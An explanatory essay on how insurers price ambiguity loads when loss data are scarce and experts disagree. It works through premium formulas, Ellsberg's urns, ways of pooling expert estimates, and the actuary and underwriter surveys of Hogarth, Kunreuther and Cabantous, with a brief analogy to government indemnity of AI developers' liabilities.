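# Ambiguity loads: pricing catastrophe insurance when there are no loss data and experts disagree

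## What an ambiguity load is

An ambiguity load is the part of an insurance premium that an insurer charges because the probability of a loss is uncertain or disputed. Most insurance has little need for one. A motor insurer with several hundred thousand customers can use last year's crashes to predict next year's to within a small margin, and set its prices accordingly. Nobody can do this for the strongest hurricanes, terrorist attacks or political upheavals. Experts disagree about how likely these events are, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, and insurers tend to charge more to cover them than they would for a risk with the same average cost and a well-established probability.

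### The parts of a premium

Suppose a policy pays $10 million if a certain accident happens in the coming year, and everyone accepts that the chance is 1%. The expected loss is the probability of each loss times its size, summed over all the losses the policy covers. This policy covers only one, so its expected loss is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. An insurer that charged only $100,000 would cover its claims in the long run but not its salaries and commissions, so it adds an amount for expenses, say $20,000.

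An insurer also needs capital. The philosopher Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, imagines an insurer with one customer at each of 100 sites, and a 5% chance each year that a large hurricane strikes any given site. If each customer pays 10% of the insured loss, the insurer collects enough to cover ten full claims a year and expects to pay five. If storms strike the sites independently, more than ten claims will arrive only about one year in ninety. But hurricanes tend to hit many policyholders together. In the extreme case, where one storm hits all 100 sites or none, the insurer still pays five claims a year on average, but it pays nothing in nineteen years out of twenty and 100 claims in the other. Premiums cover only ten of those claims, so the insurer needs capital to cover the other ninety. The investors who supply it could earn a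 return elsewhere, and the capital load is the part of the premium that compensates them.

The economists Dietz and Walker (2016), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, write the whole price as a short formula:

premium = L + y × (Z′ − Z)

L is the expected loss, including administrative costs, and y is the annual cost of a dollar of capital. Z is the capital the insurer holds before it takes on the contract, and Z′ is the capital it must hold afterwards to keep its chance of ruin below a set level. If the $10 million policy requires the insurer to hold another $600,000, and capital costs 10% a year, the capital load is $60,000 and the premium is $180,000.

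Now suppose the experts disagree. One puts the chance of the accident at 0.2%, the other puts it at 1.8%, and the insurer trusts them equally. The average is still 1% and the expected loss is still $100,000. But the insurer worries that the higher estimate may be right, so it holds $900,000 against the policy instead of $600,000. Holding the extra $300,000 costs $30,000 a year, and this cost is the ambiguity load.

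| Part of the premium | Everyone accepts 1% | Experts split, 0.2% and 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expenses | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Capital load | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Ambiguity load | $0 | $30,000 |
| Premium | $180,000 | $210,000 |

Actuaries also use the term "pure premium" for the price before expenses and commissions. Despite its name, a pure premium may include both loads as well as the expected loss. In the right-hand column, it would be $190,000.

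In an earlier working paper, also called *Ambiguity and insurance*, Walker and Dietz (2012) split the price into expected loss, a "risk load" (the capital load above) and an ambiguity load, which is zero when every model gives the same distribution of losses. In one of their cases, the models disagree only about the average loss, and the insurer keeps its chance of ruin within the limit even under the most pessimistic model. The capital it holds then rises by half the distance between the highest and lowest averages, so the load grows with the disagreement even if the midpoint stays the same. Real insurers are probably less systematic. Dietz and Walker remark that the industry does not appear to have codified the practice, and that underwriters may often use rough calculations and rules of thumb.

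### Risk, ambiguity and Ellsberg's urns

The underlying distinction comes from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured with a numerical probability and held that some uncertainty cannot be. Later theorists doubted that this distinction affected behaviour. People bet on all sorts of one-off events, and if their bets are consistent enough, an observer can infer the probabilities they act on. The statistician L. J. Savage had drawn up axioms for consistent betting, and anyone who obeys them behaves as though every uncertainty were a risk.

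Ellsberg (1961) gave the best-known counterexample in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black, in a proportion unknown to the bettor. Urn II holds 50 of each. The bettor chooses an urn and wins $100 if a red ball is drawn from it. Most people choose Urn II, and they choose it again when the same prize is offered for a black ball. Yet within either urn, they do not care whether they bet on red or black.

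No set of probabilities fits these choices. Someone who would rather bet on red from Urn II than from Urn I must think the probability of drawing red from Urn I is less than one half, and the same reasoning applies to black. But Urn I contains only red and black balls, so the two probabilities must add up to one.

Ellsberg posed the question to colleagues as a hypothetical. A number of them, including Savage, stood by their choices after seeing that they conflicted with the axioms. Others obeyed the axioms, and some preferred Urn I. A small sample from Urn I, with one red ball and one black, did not change the pattern much. These were informal findings, but many laboratory experiments since have found the same majority preference. In Ellsberg's interpretation, people in this position give bad outcomes somewhat more weight than their own best guesses warrant, though they do not expect the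 worst.

An insurer takes the other side of the bet. Suppose it sells a policy that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn. For Urn II the expected loss is $50, and adding $5 for expenses makes the price $55. For Urn I the insurer has no reason to favour either colour, so its averaged expected loss is also $50. Suppose it still charges $60 for the policy on red, and the same for a matching policy on black. It can't justify the price on red by saying that red balls are probably more common, since it charges as much for black. A customer who buys both policies on a single draw pays $120 to receive a certain $100. The same pair on Urn II costs $110, and no belief about the contents of Urn I explains the $10 difference.

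Ambiguity in this sense covers more than missing information. For Ellsberg, it depends on the amount, type and reliability of the information, and on whether it all points to the same conclusion. Ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, if the evidence or the experts conflict. An underwriter with five detailed models that disagree may therefore be no better placed than one with no models.

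### What would show ambiguity aversion in an insurer

An insurer shows ambiguity aversion when it charges more for an ambiguous contract than for one with a known probability of loss, and the averaged expected loss of the first equals the expected loss of the second. A high premium alone doesn't show this. Dietz and Walker interpret the survey evidence by the same test. Researchers asked actuaries and underwriters to price hypothetical contracts in two versions, one that gave the probability of loss and one that withheld it or left it vague, and they quoted higher prices for the second. The formal definition in Walker and Dietz is stricter. One portfolio counts as more ambiguous than another only if their whole averaged distributions of losses match, not just the means. The stricter condition makes sense because contracts with the same expected loss may require very different amounts of capital,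 as with a 1% chance of losing $10 million and a 10% chance of losing $1 million. Pricing those two differently would not reveal an insurer's attitude to ambiguity.

A premium increase caused by a change of belief can be mistaken for an ambiguity load. Suppose a third expert joins the two in the example above and puts the chance of the accident at 4%. The equally weighted average rises from 1% to 2%, and the expected loss doubles to $200,000. An insurer that raises its premium by $100,000 for this reason has added no ambiguity load. Or suppose the underwriter decides that the pessimist is the better judge of the original two experts and gives her three-quarters of the weight. The average rises to 1.4%, and the price again goes up because the underwriter's belief has changed. Researchers can hold these beliefs fixed in a survey, at least roughly, but this is much harder with market prices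 because insurers seldom publish the weights behind their quotes.

The test also shows that an insurer's prices follow a certain pattern, but not why. An insurer might pass it because its managers dislike ambiguity, or because a regulator requires it to hold more capital when its models give different estimates.

### When there are no loss data

The phrase "no loss data" usually means that some data exist but are not enough to determine how often the loss occurs. This can happen because the event is rare, the conditions behind it are changing, or the thing insured is new.

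Rarity is the hardest of these to overcome. Suppose an accident has an annual probability of either 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and thirty years have passed without one. The chance of thirty years without an accident is 97% if the annual probability is 1 in 1,000 and 74% if it is 1 in 100. The thirty years therefore favour the lower figure by odds of only about 1.3 to 1, while the expected losses differ tenfold. Data are thin even for hurricanes, which are more common. Bradley notes that the standard database of hurricanes striking the Atlantic coast of the United States has about 300 storms in it, only a third of them major. Once the storms are split by region, there are far too few for a reliable statistical model, and modellers often create artificial storms to fill the gaps.

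Past losses also go out of date. Cities spread into exposed areas, governments build flood defences and rewrite building standards, and climate change is expected to push the variables that drive hurricanes outside their historical range. A new technology has no loss history of its own.

Insurers then use substitutes for loss data. The most elaborate is the catastrophe model, a computer simulation that generates thousands of possible events, estimates the damage each would do to the insured property, and converts the damage into claims. A cheaper method is to ask experts for a probability. Insurers can also use the loss record of an older hazard that seems similar, though the estimate then depends a good deal on who chooses the hazard.

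None of these reliably yields a single number. Bradley reports that Risk Management Solutions, a leading modelling firm, combines 13 models to get its preferred estimate of how often hurricanes make landfall. Modelling firms typically weight each model by how well it would have predicted past events, but there are so few past events that the scores hardly separate good models from bad ones. The firms' averages also differ, so the insurer still has a range of estimates.

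### Two ways to average

To compute an expected loss from such a range, the insurer has to combine the estimates. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of a $100 million loss at 1 in 100, and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. Arithmetic pooling takes the weighted average of the probabilities. With equal weights, this is (0.01 + 0.0001) ÷ 2 = 0.00505, or about 1 in 198. Geometric pooling averages the logarithms of the probabilities, which here means taking the square root of their product, √(0.01 × 0.0001) = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. (Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives almost the same answer, 1 in 996.) The expected loss is $505,000 by the arithmetic rule and $100,000 by the geometric one.

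The two results differ by a factor of five because the averaging rules respond differently to extreme estimates, not because of ambiguity aversion. The higher estimate supplies 99% of the arithmetic average, so that average would barely change if the optimist lowered her figure to 1 in a million. The same change would cut the geometric average by a factor of ten.

Arithmetic pooling gives the right expected loss if the insurer accepts the weights as its probabilities that each expert is correct. If an insurer sold 20,000 such policies on unrelated hazards, each with the same pair of conflicting estimates, and the equal weights were sound, the pessimist would be right about roughly 10,000 of them and the optimist about the rest. The first group would produce about 100 losses and the second about one. The total of 101 matches the arithmetic average, whereas premiums set at the geometric rate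 would pay for only 20. Dietz and Walker use the same rule in their model, where the expected loss is an average over all the candidate models, weighted by the insurer's belief in each.

The calculation depends on the condition about the weights. It is not justified if a weight of one half means only that the insurer declined to choose between two experts. Geometric pooling is better suited to cases where each expert has made a noisy estimate of one true probability, with errors of orders of magnitude in either direction, so that the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is a sensible best guess. Even then, if the insurer remains unsure of the true probability, it has to calculate the expected loss by averaging arithmetically over the remaining uncertainty, not from the best guess alone.

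### Reasons for a load, and the public case

An ambiguity load is an amount added to the price after this averaging, and insurers might have several reasons for adding it. If the pessimistic expert is right about one policy, she is probably right about every similar policy in the book, so the losses arrive together. An insurer that has to stay solvent even under the worst of its models needs more capital, which costs money. A rival with better information will take the better risks and leave the insurer with the customers it has underpriced. Or the people who set the price may dislike not knowing the odds, as Ellsberg's bettors did, whether or not that dislike is rational.

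A government that promises to pay AI developers' liabilities above a set amount, in return for an indemnity fee, is in much the same position as these insurers. It has no record of catastrophic AI losses to work from, and the expert estimates it could gather differ by orders of magnitude. It must decide how to pool those estimates and whether its financial backing has a cost that developers should bear. It must also decide whether to charge developers more because the experts disagree, and if so, how much more.

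## Surveys of actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers

Between 1989 and 1995 the psychologist Robin Hogarth, the economist Howard Kunreuther and several colleagues published a series of surveys that asked actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers to price hypothetical risks. Actuaries work out a recommended price from data. Underwriters decide whether to offer cover and set the final price. Reinsurers insure the insurers, usually by paying the part of a loss above a set amount. All three groups quoted higher prices when the probability was ambiguous, but these loads varied a good deal. The largest appeared in a case where standard economic theory predicts no load.

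### A computer warranty

In *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) report a postal survey of 1,165 North American members of the Casualty Actuarial Society. Usable prices came from 463 of them (40%), and the typical respondent had worked as an actuary for 12 years. Each actuary advised an imaginary manufacturer, Computeez, on a one-year warranty for one component of a new computer. A breakdown cost $100 to repair, and no machine could have more than one. The actuaries had to name the lowest pure premium per machine they would recommend.

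The researchers varied four things: the number of machines (10,000 or 100,000), the chance of a breakdown (0.1%, 1% or 10%), whether machines failed independently or all together, and whether the chance was known or ambiguous. In the known versions, experts had run several tests and agreed on the figure. In the ambiguous versions, the test results had confused the experts, who disagreed considerably, and actuaries were told to have no confidence in the figure, though it was still "your best estimate". Different actuaries priced each of the 24 versions.

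The published medians are in "coverage per dollar", the amount of cover that a dollar of premium buys. At a 1% chance of loss, a premium equal to the expected loss buys $100 of cover per dollar. With 100,000 machines and independent failures, median coverage at 1% was 95 when the chance was known and 50 when it was ambiguous. Dividing the $100 repair cost by these figures gives prices of $1.05 and $2.00. When all the machines failed together, the medians were 82 for a known chance and 9 for an ambiguous one, which give prices of $1.22 and $11.11. The table gives the converted prices for all three probabilities.

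| Chance of breakdown | Expected loss | Independent, known | Independent, ambiguous | All together, known | All together, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 1% | $1.00 | $1.05 | $2.00 | $1.22 | $11.11 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $25.00 |

At $11.11 a machine, the warranty would break even only if the true chance of a breakdown were 11%.

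Each of these medians comes from between 14 and 22 actuaries, and the ninefold jump at 1% is an extreme result. For the same risk with 10,000 machines, Hogarth and Kunreuther report that the average ratio of expected loss to price fell from 0.51 to 0.40, which corresponds to a price rise of just over a quarter. Across all the probabilities and both fleet sizes, the average ratios imply that ambiguity raised prices by about half when failures were independent and by about two-thirds when they happened together. These pooled comparisons use some 450 answers, so they are a better guide to what actuaries do than any single cell of the table. Differences of this size would very rarely arise by chance.

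### Tanks, earthquakes and excess cover

Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, compare actuaries with underwriters and reinsurers. They wrote to 190 randomly chosen insurance companies and received 171 questionnaires from underwriters at 43 of them, a response rate of 19%. Each underwriter priced an unnamed peril and one concrete risk, either earthquake damage to a factory or liability for a leaking underground tank of toxic chemicals. In the tabulated cases, the chance of loss was 1% and the best estimate of the loss was $1 million. They also tried to reach the whole American reinsurance industry with 1,390 questionnaires and got 123 valid answers, or 9%. The reinsurers priced cover for losses above a threshold, at a probability of 0.5%.

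| Respondents and risk | Expected loss | Premium, known probability | Premium, ambiguous probability | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters, unnamed peril | $10,000 | $15,900 | $24,400 | 54% |
| Underwriters, earthquake | $10,000 | $19,600 | $23,300 | 19% |
| Underwriters, underground tank | $10,000 | $17,500 | $27,000 | 54% |
| Reinsurers, unnamed peril | $5,000 | $4,200 | $6,300 | 50% |
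| Reinsurers, earthquake | $5,000 | $6,900 | $8,700 | 26% |
| Reinsurers, defective product | $5,000 | $8,500 | $14,300 | 69% |

These premiums are also converted from average coverage per dollar, and the reinsurers' figures are scaled to $1 million of cover. Averaging coverage rather than prices reduces the effect of very high quotes, so the plain average of the underwriters' quotes would be at least as high as the figures in the table.

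For the tank, the ambiguity load was $9,500, nearly as much as the expected loss. The premium for the known risk already exceeded the expected loss by $7,500, although underwriters were instructed to leave out expenses, commissions and profit. Kunreuther and colleagues suspect that respondents were thinking of the risk as an addition to a full book of business, in which case much of the $7,500 is a capital load. The researchers also made the size of the loss uncertain, anywhere from nothing to $2 million. With a known probability, this raised the tank premium to $24,400. Ambiguity about the probability raised it further to $32,300, a load of $7,900, which is a little smaller than when the size of the loss was certain.

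Earthquakes carried the smallest ambiguity load in both groups. Perhaps respondents doubted that experts could agree on the chance of an earthquake, and so charged for ambiguity even in the version that was supposed to have none. The underwriters' figures fit this guess, since they priced earthquake highest when the probability was known.

The reinsurers' price levels are harder to trust. Their average price for the unnamed peril with a known probability was below the expected loss, and no reinsurer could charge so little for long. A few very low quotes may have pulled the average down, or respondents may have read the question differently. The increase from one column to the next is more informative, because each reinsurer's peculiarities affect both prices.

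### Why ambiguity makes policies move together

Economists have a good reason to expect a load when an insurer sells many policies. Suppose an insurer sells n policies that each pay L with probability p, and that claims are independent given p. The insurer does not know p, but its beliefs about p have mean m and variance v.

Take one policy first. It pays with overall probability m, so the variance of the number of claims on it is m(1 − m), whatever the value of v. Now take two policies. If p were known to equal m, both would pay with probability m². Because p is uncertain, the chance that both pay is the average of p², which is m² + v. The extra v is the covariance between them. A claim on one policy is evidence that p is high, and therefore that the other is likelier to pay as well. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of policies, so the variance of total losses is

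variance = L²[nm(1 − m) + n(n − 1)v]

Suppose there are 100,000 policies and p is either 0.5% or 1.5%, with equal odds. The mean of p is 1% and its variance, v, is 0.000025. If the insurer knew that p was 1%, it would expect 1,000 claims, with a standard deviation of √990, or about 31. Uncertainty about p adds about 250,000 to the variance of the number of claims, which raises the standard deviation to 501. The insurer will face about 500 claims or about 1,500, and selling more policies will not narrow that gap in percentage terms. Yet the correlation between any two policies is only 0.0025, too small to notice in a single pair.

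An insurer that dislikes large swings in its results should therefore charge more. Hogarth and Kunreuther prove that it will do so if it cares only about the mean and variance of its losses. Some actuaries use such a rule, adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the expected loss. If the multiple is one, the Computeez warranty costs $1.03 per machine when p is known to be 1%, and $1.50 when p is either 0.5% or 1.5%. If p is either zero or 2%, the price is $2.00, which is what the median actuary charged for independent failures. A plausible spread of beliefs and an ordinary pricing rule could therefore produce the actuaries' figure, though this doesn't prove that they reasoned this way.

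Correlation matters in another way to an insurer that monitors its chance of insolvency. Kunreuther and colleagues cite Larry Berger and Kunreuther's finding that premiums are higher when a company caps its chance of ruin. In the example, a reserve for 1,200 claims would be ample if p were known but too small about half the time if p were uncertain.

### The load that correlation cannot explain

With one policy, n(n − 1) is zero, so ambiguity adds nothing to the variance. It also adds nothing when all the machines fail together, because the fleet then behaves like a single policy with a payout of $10 million. If experts put the chance of this at 0.5% and 1.5%, and the insurer trusts them equally, it faces a 1% chance of losing $10 million, the same as if everyone agreed on 1%. Hogarth and Kunreuther show that an insurer that maximises expected utility, meaning the average value it places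 on its possible outcomes, would charge the same in both cases, however much it disliked risk.

The actuaries charged $1.22 in one case and $11.11 in the other. The underwriters also priced a single factory or tank, and they charged about 50% more for ambiguity in two of their three scenarios. These comparisons meet even the stricter test in the previous section, provided respondents took the stated best estimate as their average.

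The gap between the actuaries' prices for ambiguous and known risks is partly due to how little they charged for the known risk. Under the rule that adds one standard deviation to the expected loss, the warranty on machines that all fail together would cost about $10.95 per machine whether the probability was known or ambiguous, which is close to the actuaries' ambiguous price of $11.11. The median actuary who knew the probability charged only $1.22, hardly more than for independent failures, even though a 1% chance of a $10 million loss would tie up a great deal of capital. Many respondents seem to have thought it enough to charge the expected loss when the probability was known, and to have worried about the size of the disaster only when the probability was in doubt. Some of the apparent ambiguity load may therefore be a capital load that they should have charged in both cases.

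The way actuaries interpreted "best estimate" may also explain the loads. Hogarth and Kunreuther chose the phrase to keep respondents' beliefs the same in both versions, but a best estimate need not be an average. An actuary who thought 0.1% and 10% equally likely could reasonably give 1% as the best estimate, since it is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The average would be 5.05%, making the expected loss per machine $5.05 instead of $1. Such differences would also produce the largest proportional loads at the smallest probabilities, because a small estimate can be too low by much more than it can be too high. The table shows this pattern. The survey did not collect the range of probabilities each actuary had in mind, so its results cannot distinguish this explanation from aversion to ambiguity.

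A third possibility is that respondents wanted the insurer to stay within its insolvency limit even if the most pessimistic expert was right. Suppose a company tolerates a ruin probability of 1.2% a year. A known probability of 1% is within that limit, and so is an average estimate of 1%, but one expert's estimate of 1.5% exceeds it. If the company takes that expert seriously, it must find capital for the full $10 million.

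Hogarth and Kunreuther also discuss the winner's curse. When several insurers bid for a risk that none of them can estimate well, the lowest bidder tends to be the one that has underestimated it, so a careful insurer adds a load to its bid. This is a sound reason for a load in a competitive market, but the Computeez actuary was advising a manufacturer about its own warranty and had no rivals. The winner's curse would therefore explain the answers only if actuaries add the load out of habit.

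The people setting the price may also be protecting themselves. An actuary has to justify a recommendation to an underwriter, and a high price on an uncertain risk is easier to defend than a low one that leads to a loss. Managers may lose their careers if their company fails, and unlike shareholders, they cannot spread that risk over many firms. Kunreuther and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people avoided ambiguity more strongly when they expected others to scrutinise their choices.

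The surveys therefore support two different loads. When an insurer sells many similar policies, ambiguity makes its total losses more variable, and the load covers a real cost. For a single large event, the average probability of a loss is the same with or without ambiguity, so the variance of losses cannot justify the ninefold increase, and the insurer needs one of the other explanations.

### Rules of thumb and refusals

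Seventy actuaries explained in notes on their questionnaires how they reached a price. Nearly all started with the expected loss. Thirty calculated it and then quoted a higher price without saying how they arrived at it. Another 20 quoted the expected loss itself, 15 multiplied it by an explicit factor, and 5 added an amount based on the standard deviation.

One actuary, pricing an ambiguous 0.1% chance of a $100 loss, added a "20% hedge" to the ten-cent expected loss and quoted 12 cents. Another priced a $100,000 loss at two ambiguous probabilities. At 1%, the actuary multiplied the $1,000 expected loss by 100/70 and rounded the result up to $1,450. At 65%, the multiplier was only 100/80, for a price of $81,250. Because both probabilities were ambiguous, it is unclear how much of the increase was for ambiguity. A third actuary priced a 35% chance of losing $100,000 both as a known probability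 and as an ambiguous one. The price was $35,000, equal to the expected loss, when the probability was known, and $43,750 when it was ambiguous. The actuary had multiplied the expected loss by 1.25 and labelled this a "conf factor", presumably for confidence.

No respondent explained in the notes why the factor should be 1.25 rather than 1.1 or 2. Hogarth and Kunreuther found no guidance in the actuarial literature either. Textbooks recommended adding a security loading, or a multiple of the standard deviation, but left its size to judgment. No respondent wrote out a calculation that kept the chance of ruin below a limit, but several complained that the scenario did not state how much the company could afford to lose. In interviews, actuaries described a two-stage process in which the insurer first checks how the largest possible loss would affect its whole portfolio, then sets a price only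 if it could accept that effect.

Six actuaries returned the Computeez questionnaire but refused to insure the risk. All six had an ambiguous version, and in five of these the machines failed together. The average prices exclude these actuaries, so they understate the whole group's reaction. A separate volunteer, considering machines that failed together with an ambiguous 10% chance, was inclined either to refuse or to charge "near 100 cents to the dollar", a premium about as large as the payout.

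Because so few reinsurers responded by post, Kunreuther and colleagues also interviewed some. In the preliminary results, reinsurers would probably write the policy, and might charge more, if experts disagreed about the probability or the risk was merely unfamiliar. They tended to decline at any price if they suspected that someone was withholding an important fact, or if they could not tell how good the information was. This makes sense as a defence against adverse selection, in which customers who know they are bad risks are the keenest to buy. Raising the premium does not solve that problem, because it drives away the good risks first.

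### Anchoring and adjustment

Hogarth had worked out a psychological theory of such adjustments with Hillel Einhorn, a colleague at Chicago. Einhorn and Hogarth (1983), in *Ambiguity and Uncertainty in Probabilistic Inference*, developed it for the problem of judging unreliable witnesses. Suppose two of three bystanders say that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green. A person judging the evidence starts from two-thirds, the anchor, then imagines how the reports might have come out differently and adjusts the figure. Hogarth (1988), in *Ambiguity and Competitive Decision Making*, gives a version that applies to gains and losses:

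S(p) = p + θ(1 − p − p^β)

Here p is the anchor, such as an expert's estimate, and S(p) is the weight the person gives the event when deciding. θ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how ambiguous the probability seems. The term θ(1 − p) raises the weight to reflect the higher probabilities the person imagines, and θp^β lowers it to reflect the lower ones. β describes how much the person dwells on the higher probabilities relative to the lower ones. People facing a loss tend to dwell on the higher ones, which corresponds to a β above 1, because a larger β makes p^β smaller and so lowers the weight by less.

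With an anchor of 1%, θ of 0.1 and β of 2, the weight is 0.01 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.01 − 0.0001), or about 0.109, and a warranty on a $100 repair would cost $10.90. Most of the adjustment comes from the anchor's position rather than from pessimism. There are 99 percentage points above the anchor and only one below it, so even a person who gives equal attention to both sides will adjust upwards. With these values of θ and β, the adjustment falls to zero at an anchor of about 62% and is negative above that, so ambiguity should make cover for a very likely loss cheaper.

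The formula gets the direction of the actuaries' loads right and accounts for the way the proportional load shrinks as losses become more likely, from ten times the known price at 0.1% to twice the known price at 10% for machines that fail together. It predicts the amounts less well. If β is 2, θ has to be about 0.009 to reproduce the median price at 0.1%, 0.10 at 1% and 0.17 at 10%, but θ should be roughly constant because the description of the ambiguity was the same each time. And if θ stayed at 0.1, an insurer would give a one-in-a-million accident a weight of about 10%, which is absurd. The formula is therefore a poor way to calculate loads on very rare events, even if it has merits as psychology.

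Hogarth tested a related prediction on 137 managers from life insurance companies. Those playing buyers chose between a machine with a warranty and the same machine without one for $2,000 less. The machine had a 10% chance of needing a $10,000 repair. The share choosing the warranty was 32% when this probability was well established and 64% when it was ambiguous. Like an insurer, a buyer who declines the warranty will probably make a small gain but has a small chance of a large loss. The managers playing sellers were in the reverse position, and ambiguity made no significant difference to their choices.

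The weights in this theory are not probabilities. For a loss with an anchor of 50%, the same values of θ and β give a weight of 0.525, so the weights for red and black in Ellsberg's unknown urn would add up to 1.05. An insurer that used these weights to set prices would overcharge a customer who bought both policies, as in the previous section. The theory describes how people arrive at a load but doesn't give a reason to charge one.

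### Loads added at several stages

If actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers each adjust a price by judgment, they may load it for the same ambiguity more than once. An underwriter who receives a pure premium that the actuary has already loaded may mistake it for a plain expected loss and add a second load for the same disagreement among experts. If the company buys reinsurance, the reinsurer's price will contain another load, which the underwriter passes on to the customer.

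Suppose the expected loss is $10,000 and an actuary, an underwriter and a reinsurer each add 25% for ambiguity. The actuary recommends $12,500 and the underwriter raises it to $15,625. If the reinsurer took over the whole risk, the price to the customer would reach $19,531, which is 95% above the expected loss. In practice reinsurers cover only part of a loss, so the third increase would usually be smaller.

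Kunreuther and colleagues warn that actuaries and underwriters may both raise the price for the same ambiguity, but they have no measurements of this. They surveyed each group separately and did not follow a single risk from the actuary's recommendation to the final quote. An underwriter might well know the actuary's habits and allow for them. In any case, the remedy they propose would take little effort. Actuaries would disclose their adjustments when they recommend a price, and underwriters would record their own, so the company could check for duplication.

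### Hypothetical prices and real ones

No respondent stood to lose money or customers by quoting too much. In a real market, a rival with a smaller load could take the business, so competition might reduce a load that reflected only discomfort with ambiguity. But it might not, because catastrophes are rare and an insurer can wait decades to learn whether its price was right. Hogarth and Kunreuther used surveys because they could not find sets of real transactions that differed only in ambiguity.

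The low response rates, especially the reinsurers' 9%, also make the results less reliable. Kunreuther and colleagues had promised the reinsurers anonymity and could not investigate who had failed to reply. Hogarth and Kunreuther saw no reason why the actuaries who ignored their letter would have answered differently. But people who would never insure an ambiguous risk may have thrown the questionnaire away, in which case the surveys understate the aversion to ambiguity. People with a special interest in the subject may have been more willing to reply, with unknown effects. Each underwriter saw the known and ambiguous cases in the same questionnaire, and the contrast may have encouraged different prices. The Computeez actuaries saw only one version, so their pooled results are more convincing evidence that a load exists.

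The tank survey does not show how large the ambiguity load was in the actual market for tank insurance. Underwriters in the survey assumed a 1% chance of loss, while the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that at least a quarter of the country's underground tanks were already leaking. Few companies offered cover, and many owners relied on state funds, whose implied premiums were reportedly a tenth of what commercial insurers would charge. Taxes on petrol distributors helped to pay for those funds, so the difference in premiums does not measure the ambiguity load either.

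Hogarth and Kunreuther give one real price. In 1986 a television manufacturer promised to pay for sets bought in Belgium during a six-month promotion if Belgium won the football World Cup. It paid about $30,000 to insure against a loss of $300,000. Bookmakers offered odds of 25 to 1 on Belgium, implying an expected loss of about $11,500, so the premium was 2.6 times the expected loss. That ratio is higher than for most of the surveyed prices, but the premium had to cover the insurer's expenses and profit as well as any load for ambiguity.

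## Experts who conflict and experts who agree on a range

The actuaries who priced the Computeez warranty knew that experts disagreed, but not by how much, so nobody can tell what average they had in mind. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) quantified the disagreement and distinguished two forms of it. They used "imprecise ambiguity" for cases where experts agree only on a range of probabilities, and "conflict ambiguity" for cases where each expert gives a precise probability but the figures differ. Insurers quoted premiums 25% to 30% higher in these cases than for a known probability. However, an insurer with no dislike of ambiguity could have raised its price by nearly as much by averaging the experts' figures.

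### One risk in three versions

The researchers ran the experiment online in 2008 and recruited participants through American insurance trade associations. Eighty people completed it, about two-thirds of them actuaries. The associations announced the survey to all their members, so the response rate is unknown.

Participants imagined working for a company that insured 1,000 homes against flood, hurricane or fire. Severe damage to a home would cost the company $100,000. Two modelling firms that the company regularly used had estimated the annual chance of such damage. In the known version, both firms were confident that it was 1%. In the range version, both found a precise estimate difficult but agreed that the chance lay between 0.5% and 2%. In the conflict version, one firm confidently estimated 0.5% and the other 2%.

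Each participant priced three scenarios, each with a different hazard and a different version, such as fire with conflict, flood with a range and hurricane with a known probability. Between 25 and 29 people priced each of the nine combinations. They stated the lowest annual premium they would charge, before administrative costs, for a one-year contract and for a 20-year contract with a fixed annual premium. Cabantous and colleagues intended these prices to exclude the cost of capital too, but the questionnaire mentioned only administrative costs, so some participants may have included a capital load.

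| One-year premium (geometric mean) | Known, 1% | Range, 0.5% to 2% | Conflict, 0.5% or 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All hazards | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Across all hazards, participants charged 25% more when experts agreed on a range than when the probability was known, and 30% more when experts conflicted. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001; F = 14.6 for the range and 22.5 for the conflict). The increases for 20-year contracts were slightly smaller, at 21% and 24%, and also significant. Forty-one of the 80 participants charged more in both ambiguous scenarios than in the known one, and 16 did so in only one of them.

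Dietz and Niehoerster (2019) cite the experiment as one of several that consistently found higher prices under ambiguity. Prices were higher in this experiment, but the known risk had a lower expected loss than the ambiguous one, so not all of the increase can count as an ambiguity load.

### The 1% benchmark

The researchers chose 1% for the known version because it is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range (√(0.5 × 2) = 1). The arithmetic mean is 1.25%, so an insurer that gave the two conflicting firms equal weight would calculate an expected loss of $1,250 per home, compared with $1,000 in the known version. It would charge 25% more even without adding an ambiguity load.

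Weighting the two firms equally is a natural reading of the scenario. Cabantous and colleagues say they used two similar firms so that participants would consider them equally reliable. To get an average of 1%, an insurer would have to give the firm that estimated 0.5% twice the weight of the other. The insurer might still use the geometric mean as its best guess at the true probability, but it could not base its expected loss on that guess alone.

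The shared range leaves more room for interpretation. If every value between 0.5% and 2% is equally likely, the average is again 1.25%. If the insurer spreads its belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that it considers the true figure as likely to be below 1% as above it, the average is about 1.08%. An insurer with no ambiguity aversion might then charge only 8% more than for a known 1% risk.

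A fair test would compare both ambiguous versions with a known risk of 1.25%, which the experiment did not include. Cabantous and colleagues do not report the following estimates of its price, which are recalculated from their published figures. For the known 1% risk, participants charged 28% above the expected loss. If they added the same percentage at 1.25%, the premium would be $1,601. The actual premium for the range, $1,596, is $5 lower, and the premium for the conflict is $67 higher, a load of 4%. If participants instead added the $281 they added at 1%, the premium would be $1,531, and the loads would be $65 (4%) for the range and $137 (9%) for the conflict.

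Under the percentage assumption, the load for a range is 14% for fire but negative for flood and hurricane. The load for conflict is between 3% and 5% for each hazard. For 20-year contracts, both increases are less than 25%, so no load remains. If insurers averaged on the logarithmic scale, the load for a range is larger, and the one-year premium for the range is about 15% above the price of a known risk with the same expected loss.

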